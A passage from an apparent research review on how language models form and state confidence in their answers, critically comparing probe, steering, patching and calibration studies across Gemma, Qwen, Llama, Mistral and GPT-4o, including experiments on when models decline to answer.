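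The token probabilities came from the run in which the model first answered, while the ratings came from the second prompt. This mismatch doesn't explain why token probability accounted for so little of the variance in ratings. The average token probability explained even less of the variance in ratings from the first run (4.9%) than in ratings from the second prompt (8.4%).

The 38% is only the peak value, reached at layer 40. The interventions at the line break worked best at layers 21 to 26, where the share may have been smaller. The six summaries also describe only the answer the model gave, not how its probability was spread over other answers, and the team didn't compare the ratings with sampled agreement. If Gemma's rating partly reflected how widely its probability was spread over other birthdays, that would count towards the 38%, even though that uncertainty comes from generating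 the answer and not from a fresh evaluation of it.

The state just before the answer, which determines the probabilities for the answer's first token, provides further evidence for a separate evaluation. Steering, patching and ablation at that position all left the stated confidence unchanged. A regression on this state explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% for a regression on the state at the line break. (The regression settings were chosen differently in this analysis, which probably explains why 75% is so far above the 48% implied by the main one.) Most of the information behind the stated confidence therefore appears only once the model has an answer.

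Kale found a compatible pattern in probes that predict correctness rather than stated confidence. In five open models, these probes were usually best calibrated in the middle layers, around 16 to 24, and their calibration often worsened in the final layers. A useful confidence signal can therefore form well before the output and become harder to read by the time the model writes its rating.

### Other models and tasks

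The DeepMind team repeated the steering, patching, ablation and swap experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B. The line break again affected the rating and the control token did not, and the final colon had its effect at later layers. Steering was weaker than in Gemma. Qwen's ratings were better calibrated than Gemma's (ECE of 0.06 against 0.12) but separated right from wrong answers less well (AUROC of 0.65 against 0.71).

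In Gemma, the main pattern also held for ratings from 0 to 100 and for two other question sets, BigMath (maths) and MMLU (multiple choice). The swap was inconclusive on MMLU. Putting a high-confidence state into a low-confidence trial raised the rating only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Gemma gave mostly high ratings on MMLU, which left few low-confidence trials.

Magistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it answers, gave a more mixed result. Patching the line break restored much of the lost confidence, and swaps moved the rating towards the donor's, mainly from low to high. But ablating the line break had no more effect than the control, so the line break can influence Magistral's rating but is not necessary for it. Probes found that information about the rating built up over the reasoning and was about as strong at its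 last token as at the line break, so the model may have recovered it from there. The model also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little variation for the experiments to explain.

### A separate evaluation, but not a more accurate one

The team says that "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation" produces the stated confidence. "Automatic" is reasonable, since the line break can restore so much of the rating, but "sophisticated" is more doubtful because stated confidence identified correct answers slightly less well than token probability did. The AUROC was 0.71 for stated confidence and 0.75 for token probability, and Kumaran and colleagues found 0.74 and 0.76 in a second comparison on the same model.

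These gaps are small, and how the model is asked for its confidence matters about as much. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 on the scale from 0 to 100 and 0.68 with the short prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which reviews such comparisons, also distinguishes those that measure token probability under a prompt asking for confidence from those that don't. The DeepMind team's prompt did ask for confidence. A different protocol might reverse the ranking, but nothing here suggests that the separate evaluation is much better than the probabilities.

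*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tested more directly whether stated confidence helps to predict correctness once token probability is accounted for. In four models that answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, the study removed the part of stated confidence that token probability explains. The remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness, no better than chance. When the study instead removed the part of token probability that stated confidence explains, the remainder still scored 0.69. So stated confidence contains something beyond token probability, but in these tests it was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct.

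The same study suggests that the two signals are less separate in Gemma 3 than the 10% figure implies. It calculated one direction in the hidden states that distinguishes high from low stated confidence, and another that does the same for token probability. At layer 32, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, so they pointed largely the same way. In the newer Gemma 4 31B, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.48.

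Other experiments cast doubt on whether the rating depends on the particular answer. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, attribute much of the overconfidence of language models to their failure to take their own answers into account. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, report similar behaviour in Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. They replaced its answer to a maths problem with a different one and compared the probabilities it gave to each possible rating. These barely changed in 58% to 72% of cases, compared with 18% to 23% when they replaced the reasoning. Confidence was higher when they hid all of the reasoning and the answer than when they hid three quarters of the text.

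This result may be compatible with the patching experiment, in which erasing the answer sent Gemma's rating to the lowest class. Erasure left no meaningful word or date, whereas Yang and colleagues supplied an alternative answer. A model could easily lower its rating when "14 March" is turned into nonsense but keep it the same when "14 March" is replaced with "9 June". The experiments also differ in model size and task. Gemma 3 27B is, however, somewhat sensitive to the answer itself. When Kumaran and colleagues asked it to check answers it had not written, it detected wrong ones more reliably the less plausible they were.

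In the organist example, the 95% rating may therefore reflect the model's internal state rather than being a stock phrase. The network may have estimated how likely "14 March" was to be correct before anyone asked for a rating, and that estimate may have been too high. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examines models' internals to find the source of such inflated ratings.

### Whether answers and uncertainty share the same circuits

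*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the parts of a network that produce factual answers also produce its uncertainty, which at first looks incompatible with the result of a separate evaluation. The study tested eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on factual recall.

They measured uncertainty with a P(IK) probe like the one Kadavath and colleagues introduced, but did not retrain the model. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained the probe to predict, from the last layer's hidden state before the model wrote anything, what share of those answers were correct.

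They then damaged the network and checked whether the answers and the probe got worse together. In one test, they erased the name of the subject from a question, such as "Terence Blanchard" in a question about the instrument he plays, and restored hidden states one location at a time. If the answers and the probe use the same circuits, a state that restores half of the lost probability of the correct answer should also restore half of the probe's lost confidence. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases and did better than chance on 403 of 414 combinations of model and question.

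One exception was the question of who owns Google Street View, where restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, which is also "Google". The network may have a mechanism that suppresses copying words from the question, and the probe didn't capture its effect.

In another test, Teplica and colleagues switched off one attention layer or one processing layer at a time. The size of the change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median share of variation explained was 33%. In a third test, they switched off random sets of layers together and again found a link, with 6% to 53% of the variation shared. The layers that affect the probe's output therefore partly overlap with those that affect accuracy.

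Some of it also follows from the method. The probe reads the same hidden state that the network uses to compute the first token of its answer, so damage to that state is likely to affect both the probe's reading and the answer. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that switching off a whole layer can also impair a model's language in general.

The two results concern different kinds of confidence, so they don't conflict. The *SCIURus* probe estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, without asking it for a rating. The DeepMind team studied the rating a model gives to a finished answer. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same distinction for reasoning models. Before the reasoning, a model's confidence can reflect only how solvable the question is, but afterwards it can reflect the particular answer.

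The DeepMind experiments also tested a position just before the answer, like the one the *SCIURus* probe reads. In Gemma 3 27B, the state there held some information about the later rating, but changing the state didn't change the rating. The uncertainty that *SCIURus* locates could therefore be present in a network but have little effect on the confidence the model states.

Sharing the same layers doesn't rule out a second-order evaluation either. Every layer processes every token, so the layers that help retrieve a birthday could also help assess it once the model reaches the line break. Switching off a whole layer can't distinguish between these two uses. One could test whether the same layers serve both by switching them off while a model rates finished answers, and comparing the effect on its ratings with the effect on its accuracy.

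## Where stated confidence separates from the accuracy signal

Some information about accuracy gets lost between the hidden states that predict errors and the confidence a model states. Several teams have looked for where this happens, and some have tried to fix it by editing hidden states while the model produces its confidence rating.

### Two probes that read different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a network stores the accuracy signal and the stated confidence along separate directions. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, mostly in the base versions, and used three prompts to keep the two signals apart:

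- solve the problem, with no mention of confidence
- rate from 0 to 100 how confident you are that you can solve the problem, without solving it
- give the rating first and then solve the problem.

The model's accuracy on each problem was the share of 50 sampled solutions that were correct. A linear probe predicted this share from the hidden state at the end of the first prompt. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with binned accuracy. On held-out problems, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74. A second probe, using hidden states from the second prompt, explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

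Each probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, so the angle between two probes measures how similar they are. The cosine similarity between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 at every layer, meaning the two were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for an honest rating but fails to use it when it writes its confidence rating.

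### What a right angle between probes can prove

A cosine near zero between two probes' weights is weak evidence that the probes measure separate signals. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Even probes that make the same predictions can be at right angles. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second will have identical outputs, though their weights have a cosine of 0.

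*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* used two probes on Gemma 4 31B, one to predict whether an answer was correct and the other to predict whether the model would later stand by it. The probes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01, but the two outcomes were still related, since the model stood by its correct answers more often than its wrong ones.

Miao and Ungar found ten directions in Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence, then deleted one set and retrained the probe for the other. Without the accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. Without the confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%, depending on the layer. Deleting a probe's own directions reduced its explained variance to about zero, so the procedure removes the information it targets.

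These deletions are much better evidence than the angle, because they measure what each probe can still predict. They show that the two signals are mostly separate, with some overlap. The most strongly related combinations of the two sets correlated at up to 0.40.

We would also expect separate signals in any model whose ratings track accuracy poorly, because no single direction can predict both well if they hardly correlate across problems. The geometry therefore confirms that the network holds information about accuracy that its ratings don't reflect, as Kale's probes also showed, but it doesn't explain why the ratings omit it.

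### Rating and solving in one prompt

Miao and Ungar claim that reasoning further separates a model's stated confidence from its accuracy signal. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings, and computed an accuracy direction in the same way. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned (the cosine reached +0.26 at layer 21). When the prompt also asked for a solution, they pointed in opposing directions (the cosine reached −0.63 at layer 15). Miao and Ungar call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a reason to be confident.

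Written reasoning can't have caused this result. Under the combined prompt, the model has to give the rating before the solution, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. At most, the instruction to solve the problem changed how the model processed the text.

The rating prompt also ends where the model must write its number, while the combined prompt ends with instructions on how to format the solution. The hidden states therefore come from different stages of the task, which alone could change the angle. The headline drop from +0.26 to −0.63 also compares two different layers, so the change at any one layer may be smaller.

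A negative cosine could mean that the model gave higher ratings to problems it tended to get wrong. Miao and Ungar don't report the correlation between ratings and accuracy under the combined prompt, which would show whether this happened. They did find a practical drawback to combining the tasks, because steering the rating during a combined response lowered the model's accuracy.

### Driving the rating from outside

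To change the confidence ratings, Miao and Ungar built a steering vector by asking the same questions with 11 framings. Some told the model to assume it was probably wrong, others told it to trust its reasoning, and one added nothing. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state when the model gave ratings below 25% from the average when it gave ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences over all questions. Comparing each question with itself removes whatever makes the model doubt one question more than another, so the vector mainly captures how the model responds to an instruction to sound sure or unsure.

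Adding the vector moved the ratings in the intended direction. On maths problems, Llama's average rating was 45% without steering, 86% at the strongest positive setting shown and 18% at the strongest negative one. The strongest settings are large interventions that add a vector three quarters as long as a typical hidden state. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, since it would not raise the ratings at positive settings and lower them at negative ones. The exact sizes of the changes are less certain, because Llama's average rating on MMLU without steering is 48.5% in one set of results and 18.7% in another.

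The full method adjusts the steering for each question:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the chance of a correct answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.
2. A correction fitted on separate validation questions calibrates that estimate, which becomes the target rating.
3. A curve fitted on validation questions gives the steering strength that produces the target rating on average.
4. The model states its confidence 50 times at that strength, and the average is the final rating.

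This reduced Mistral's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. Miao and Ungar describe the overall improvement as four- to sevenfold, but the improvements in their ECE figures range from about threefold to elevenfold.

Much of the gain comes from correcting the general level of the ratings. Token probability was far too high on these maths problems, by about 73 percentage points on average for Mistral. Subtracting that one constant from every token probability would remove the excess without steering anything, and the published scores are enough to calculate the resulting Brier score:

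| Model | ECE before | ECE after steering | Brier before | Brier after steering | Brier of token probability minus a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 | about 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 | about 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 | about 0.02 |

These Brier scores compare the rating with the share of 50 solutions that were correct, so they are much lower than scores based on single answers. Steering did better than the constant for Llama and Mistral but worse for Qwen. No AUROC is available to show how well the steered ratings rank the problems.

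The target ratings also come from a probe that the experimenters trained on hidden states and correctness labels. The experimenters convert its output into a steering strength, and the model writes roughly the number they chose. This shows that someone outside the model can use information from the network to control its stated confidence, but not that the model can access that information itself. A program that displayed the probe's estimate next to the answer would give the user the same information.

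Miao and Ungar steered hidden states only along the confidence direction. Steering along the accuracy direction would test whether the model's stated confidence depends on the accuracy signal. If it does, the rating should change.

### Components that push the rating up

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the parts of a network that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers. The study used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on PopQA, MMLU and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. The models answered each question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

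The method relies on swapping answers. Suppose a model wrongly says that the organist was born on 14 March and rates its confidence at 95. The experimenters rewrite the conversation so that the model appears to have said 9 June, the true date, and ask for the rating again. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so any change in the rating must come from the new answer.

To detect small changes, the team looked at logits, the raw scores a network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. They averaged the logits for six high ratings between 70 and 99 and subtracted the average for six low ratings between 0 and 30. A large positive difference means the model is about to write a high number. Changes in this difference correlated with changes in the written rating at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

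The team then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference between the original and swapped runs. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, they were mainly feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) between layers 24 and 35 of 36. In Llama, the most influential component was an attention head in layer 14. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other datasets.

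The top 3,000 of more than half a million connections carried most of the signal on their own. Removing only those 3,000 reduced the preference for high ratings by 74% to 79%.

However, the team identified these components using only cases where the true answer lowered the model's confidence, leaving out those where it raised confidence or made little difference. When they ran the same search on cases where the true answer raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same. The original components therefore explain one kind of overconfident error, but may not explain high ratings in general.

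Further swaps on Qwen make it unlikely that these components respond to truth. Asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, the model had answered "architect". The team tried four kinds of replacement on questions like this one:

| Replacement | Example | Average change in the logit measure |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 |
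| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer lowered confidence by about the same amount whether the replacement was true, false or nonsensical. In these cases the model's confidence is high for its own answer and low for almost any other. Some of the drop could come from the form of the replacement, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* finds that stated confidence depends on how a supplied answer is written.

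These errors could also be honest mistakes if "architect" made up most of Qwen's sampled answers. The study didn't measure sampled agreement or token probability for these errors, so it can't distinguish honest mistakes from hidden doubt.

### Low calibration error from nearly constant ratings

The team also tested whether changing the top ten components would improve calibration on all questions. One method, mean ablation, replaced each component's output at the final position with its average from the swapped runs. The other subtracted a steering vector, with a strength between 0 and 1. The results for Llama on PopQA look excellent:

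| Intervention | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

The ablated model may be giving almost every answer a similar low rating. If Llama answers about 20% of these questions correctly, a constant rating of 20% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, which are almost exactly the scores under ablation. The other rows also fit an accuracy near 20%. As steering becomes stronger, the Brier score settles at about 0.16, as it would if the ratings were converging on one value close to the model's accuracy.

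Steering at strength 0.5 has a worse ECE than ablation but a better Brier score. With an accuracy of 20%, that is possible only if the ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree. Stronger steering improves the ECE but seems to erase most of that separation, so choosing the setting with the lowest ECE would give a less informative model. The study reports no AUROC, and its published scores aren't enough to tell whether any intervention improved how well the ratings rank answers.

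Correcting the written ratings with Platt scaling lowers the ECE more than editing the network does. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter curve that converts the ratings into probabilities, normally without changing their order. It reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008 and beat both ablation and the best steering in all four of the team's comparisons. The team presents its interventions as evidence about the mechanism rather than as the best way to calibrate a model. They are good evidence that these components affect the ratings, but a low ECE doesn't show that the ratings now reflect the model's internal uncertainty.

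The same steering approach reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. Nine of the model's top ten components were again the same on two datasets.

### Ratings that barely depend on the answer

Seo and colleagues attribute overconfidence to confidence ratings that don't depend on the answer being rated. To test this, they collected up to 30 answers that Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B had generated for each trivia question and removed duplicates. For multiple-choice questions, they used the listed options. They then compared the model's probability distributions over possible ratings for every pair of answers to the same question. The distributions were nearly identical for most pairs but differed a lot for a minority.

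However, near-identical ratings are often appropriate, because two different answers can both be wrong and deserve a low rating. For a question with four options, three of the six possible pairs consist of two wrong answers. Free answers to a hard trivia question may nearly all be wrong. Seo and colleagues chose pairs that differed in content, regardless of which answers were correct, so the similarity of the ratings overstates the problem.

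Two other results support their explanation better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56 across three models and three datasets, so the ratings hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models also kept giving high ratings when padding tokens replaced the answer. In the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, erasing the answer sharply lowered Gemma 3 27B's rating. The larger model may be more sensitive to the answer it is rating, but the two teams also erased the answers differently.

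Telling the models to consider their answers raised the AUROC by 0.035 at most, so Seo and colleagues trained them to do it. Their method, ADVICE, uses trivia questions that the model usually gets right. It pairs the correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model, and trains the model to rate the correct answer higher. One to two thousand questions were enough to improve the AUROC in all nine cases:

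| Model | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 to 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 to 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 to 0.77 | 0.50 to 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.58 |

The models were trained only on TriviaQA, but what they learned also applies to other kinds of questions, though the gain on the logic questions in LogiQA is small. The improvements in AUROC are more impressive than a lower ECE, because a model can lower its ECE by giving every answer the same confidence rating, but this can't improve its AUROC.

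It is less clear what the models learned, because in every training pair the correct answer is also the one the model would normally give, and the wrong answer is usually a less likely alternative. A model could succeed by giving high ratings to answers to which it assigns high probability. That skill would be useful, and close to reporting its own token probability, but it would not require separate knowledge of which answers are true.

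Ignoring the answer may also be only part of the cause. ConfTuner trains models by rewarding accurate ratings, without contrasting two answers to the same question. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was higher than ADVICE's for Mistral (0.80) and Gemma (0.83) but lower for Llama (0.66).

### A direction for hedging

Stated confidence also includes the wording of an answer. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls how uncertain an answer sounds. They had a language model score how uncertain the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B sounded. To get the direction, they took the average hidden state at the end of the questions with the most uncertain-sounding answers and subtracted the average for those with the most assertive answers.

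Adding this direction while the models generated text made their answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on two other question sets. The team computed it from the end of the question, before the answer began, so the network must already contain some indication at that point of how assertive the answer will be.

The uncertainty the model expressed in words tracked its actual uncertainty only loosely. Ji and colleagues measured actual uncertainty as the variation in meaning among sampled answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure is partly an artefact, because the model refused 43% of the questions. Repeated refusals have the same meaning, so the measure counts them as certain even though they express uncertainty. The correlation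 was higher for Llama 3.1 70B, averaging 0.60 compared with 0.34 for the 8B model.

Ji and colleagues then steered the answers that sounded more certain than the samples justified. The larger the mismatch, the harder they pushed towards uncertain wording. They had hoped to get hedged answers instead of outright refusals, but the results, averaged over three datasets, include many of both:

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after steering | Refusals | Correct answers |
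|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% to 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% to 27.9% | 48.5% to 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% to 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% to 21.2% | 45.3% to 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% to 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% to 22.1% | 35.7% to 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% to 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% to 10.1% | 64.1% to 62.9% |

Hedged errors were rare before steering. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, most of the reduction in confident errors came from extra refusals. The share of correct answers fell by about two percentage points or less, so steering mostly replaced wrong answers with refusals.

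Part of the drop in confident errors came from disturbing the network in any direction. When Ji and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B along random directions on the same questions, confident errors on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the hedging direction. The hedging direction had a much clearer advantage on NQ-Open, where confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with the hedging direction.

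As in Miao and Ungar's method, the experimenters supply the link between doubt and wording from outside the model. They measure the uncertainty by sampling answers or with a probe, calculate the mismatch, and apply the correction. Their result shows that the model can produce uncertain language when pushed, but often doesn't when its answers vary.

### Whether hedges, refusals and numbers share a mechanism

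A model could use the same internal signal to hedge, refuse and give a numerical confidence, or a different signal for each. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared all three behaviours in Qwen3-4B using short logic stories. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should answer that the pencil is in the blue box.

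The model recognised nearly all the cases where the answer was certain. In the uncertain cases, it expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in a sentence, 27% of the time when the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, and 80% of the time when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

The 80% figure may exaggerate the problem with numerical scores. The prompt asked for a score without first asking for an answer, so a 5 could mean the model was sure the question had no definite answer. The 14% figure excludes 61 responses in which the model listed the possible boxes or repeated the clues.

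Mazzaccara and colleagues then searched the middle layers for features that were more active in uncertain stories and that pushed the model towards words such as "might". Switching off the top 20 of these features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Switching off the top 20 features for certainty had no effect on the certain cases. They conclude that the model uses assertive wording by default and hedges only when a small set of features overrides that default. When those features are too weak, the model states a guess as a fact.

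Strengthening the same 20 features corrected 32 of 34 errors in ordinary sentences and 30 of 82 errors where the model should have said "I don't know". Hedging and refusing therefore share part of their mechanism in this model. Strengthening the features corrected only 1 of 241 errors in the numerical scores, but this result is harder to interpret. The model already gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95, and the features may have been too weak to overcome that. The team had also chosen the features for their effect on words, which made an effect on numbers less likely.

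The uncertainty in these stories comes from missing information in the prompt, whereas doubt about the organist's birthday comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. A model could use the same features to express both kinds but detect them in different ways, and the stories test only the first.

### An evaluation that follows the answer more than the truth

The DeepMind experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* suggest that stated confidence reflects the model's evaluation of how well an answer fits the question. Seo and colleagues found that ratings barely change from one answer to another, except in a minority of pairs with large differences. The cases that *Wired for Overconfidence* used to find its components would belong to that minority, because the team selected them for a large drop in confidence. Ratings may depend strongly on the answer in some cases and hardly at all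 in most, which would reconcile the two findings. If so, those components reveal little about the more common cases.

A model can evaluate an answer and still judge it wrongly. Qwen rated its own incorrect answer, "architect", far above "politician", "priest" and "board game", so its ratings clearly depended on the answer. A judgement based on how familiar or typical an answer seems would often produce this result, and it would fail on the same questions as the process that generated the answer.

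Miao and Ungar's model rated its chances of solving a problem before solving it or without solving it at all, so it had no answer to evaluate. The separation they found between accuracy and stated confidence may therefore not apply when a model rates a finished answer.

Models also seem to differ in how much accuracy information they leave unused after answering. In the Gemma 4 31B experiments, a linear probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, about as well as the model's stated confidence and token probability combined. A better readout of the hidden state at that position would therefore have added little to those two measures. The same hidden state predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later stand by its answer.

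## Whether internal confidence decides when the model answers or declines

A model can act on doubt without reporting it. In the organist example, it might rate "14 March" at 95% whenever someone asks how confident it is, yet choose "I don't know" if the question offers that option. A model could also give careful ratings and still answer every question. Experiments on declining therefore test whether a model's uncertainty affects its behaviour, which ratings alone can't show.

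### Questions with a way out

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by a team from Google DeepMind and Princeton, gave models the same 1,000 questions with and without an option to decline. The team took the questions from SimpleQA, a hard factual test, and rewrote them as multiple choice. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The team left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the time, so the results describe models that use the option.

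The experiment had four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of four answers. The team recorded the probability of the chosen answer, corrected by temperature scaling, and asked separately for a confidence rating.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
3. The team steered Gemma's hidden states while it chose among the five options.
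4. The prompt told the model to decline if its confidence was below a threshold, which the team varied from 0% to 100%.

In phase 2, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence, measured by token probability in phase 1, predicted which ones it declined. This effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, question wording, or how easily a search found relevant text, so the confidence measure reflects more than how hard a question looks. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

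GPT-4o seems to use its confidence only loosely when deciding whether to answer. Declining raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%, because it removed 63% of the wrong answers but also 53% of the correct ones. Its token probability had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions, so strictly applying a cutoff to that probability would probably have raised accuracy above 90% with the same number of refusals.

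It also followed the thresholds in its instructions loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%, although it had been told to answer in such cases. Gemma hardly ever declined under the same prompt until the threshold reached 80%. The team tried 20 rewordings and chose one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Whether a given level of confidence leads to an answer or a refusal evidently depends a lot on the wording of the prompt.

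### Steering the decision

In phase 3, Gemma declined 28.2% of the time without steering. Steering raised this to 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and lowered it to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. The added vectors were at most 6% as long as a typical hidden state, far smaller than Miao and Ungar's strongest interventions, so general disruption to the model probably doesn't explain these changes.

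It is less clear that the vector represents confidence. To build it, the team ranked answers by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining, then compared the hidden states at the two ends of the ranking. The vector may therefore directly change the probability of declining. The team attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving from declining to the real answers. But Gemma always picks the most probable option, so this shift is almost the same as the decision it is supposed to explain.

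*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* avoids this problem. It steered Gemma 4 31B along the direction for stated confidence described earlier, after removing the part it shares with the direction for token probability. Both directions came from hidden states recorded just after the model's answers, before any prompt had mentioned declining. Steering towards low confidence made the model decline more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model declined only about 15% of answers without steering. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed how often it declined. These results are better evidence that internal confidence affects the decision, though they come from one model and 200 test questions.

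### What a confidence rating predicts

The same study, by Kumaran, compares how well a confidence rating predicts correctness and how well it predicts a later decision to decline. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence. It later sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran calculated an AUROC for each outcome on the same answers and subtracted the one for correctness from the one for the decision:

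| Models | Median gap, stated confidence | Median gap, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four without written reasoning | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Four with written reasoning | +0.16 | −0.03 |

The models without written reasoning were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B. The models with written reasoning included Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, and token probabilities were available for only some of them.

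The gap alone would not show that stated confidence measures anything besides correctness. If a model's ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, and it declined whenever the rating was below 60, the ratings would predict its decisions perfectly and correctness only imperfectly. The part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain counts against this account. As described earlier, that part was useless for predicting correctness, yet it predicted the decision to decline with a median AUROC of 0.64, which noise alone would not do.

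However, the model is judging the same finished answer in both the rating and the decision, and the prompts are fairly similar, so a general tendency to approve of an answer could affect both. A decision with practical consequences, such as whether an agent runs a search before it answers, would be a more convincing test of commitment.

In Gemma 4, much of the information about the decision appears only after the model has answered. A probe on the hidden state predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68 at the end of the question and 0.94 just after the answer. The states after the answer also fell into two distinct groups. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, and the model later declined 15.3%.

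### Declining in the middle of a conversation

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) credits Kumaran with the commitment finding and examines what happens when a user replies to an answer. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and then had to answer them again. It got 114 right both times and 81 wrong both times. In a third message, Tran told the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice and 62% of those it had got right twice.

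On these figures, about 43 correct answers and 5 wrong ones would remain, so accuracy would rise from 58% to about 90%. The model's stated confidence in its first answers had an AUROC of only 0.56, so it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The model therefore seems to act on doubt that its ratings barely express. But when allowed to abstain, it also declined most of the questions it had first answered correctly. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.85 on the first answers, so the model probably had better information than its refusals reflected.

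The model's doubt had little effect until the user disputed the answer or supplied the right one. Asking again corrected none of the wrong answers, while supplying the right answer corrected 65. Saying "I think that's wrong" without explanation corrected 12 but turned 71 right answers into wrong ones.

Tran's results only partly fit the commitment finding. When the user simply asked again, Qwen2.5-7B's average stated confidence fell by 0.10, but only five answers changed between right and wrong. The other model families did not consistently show this drop.

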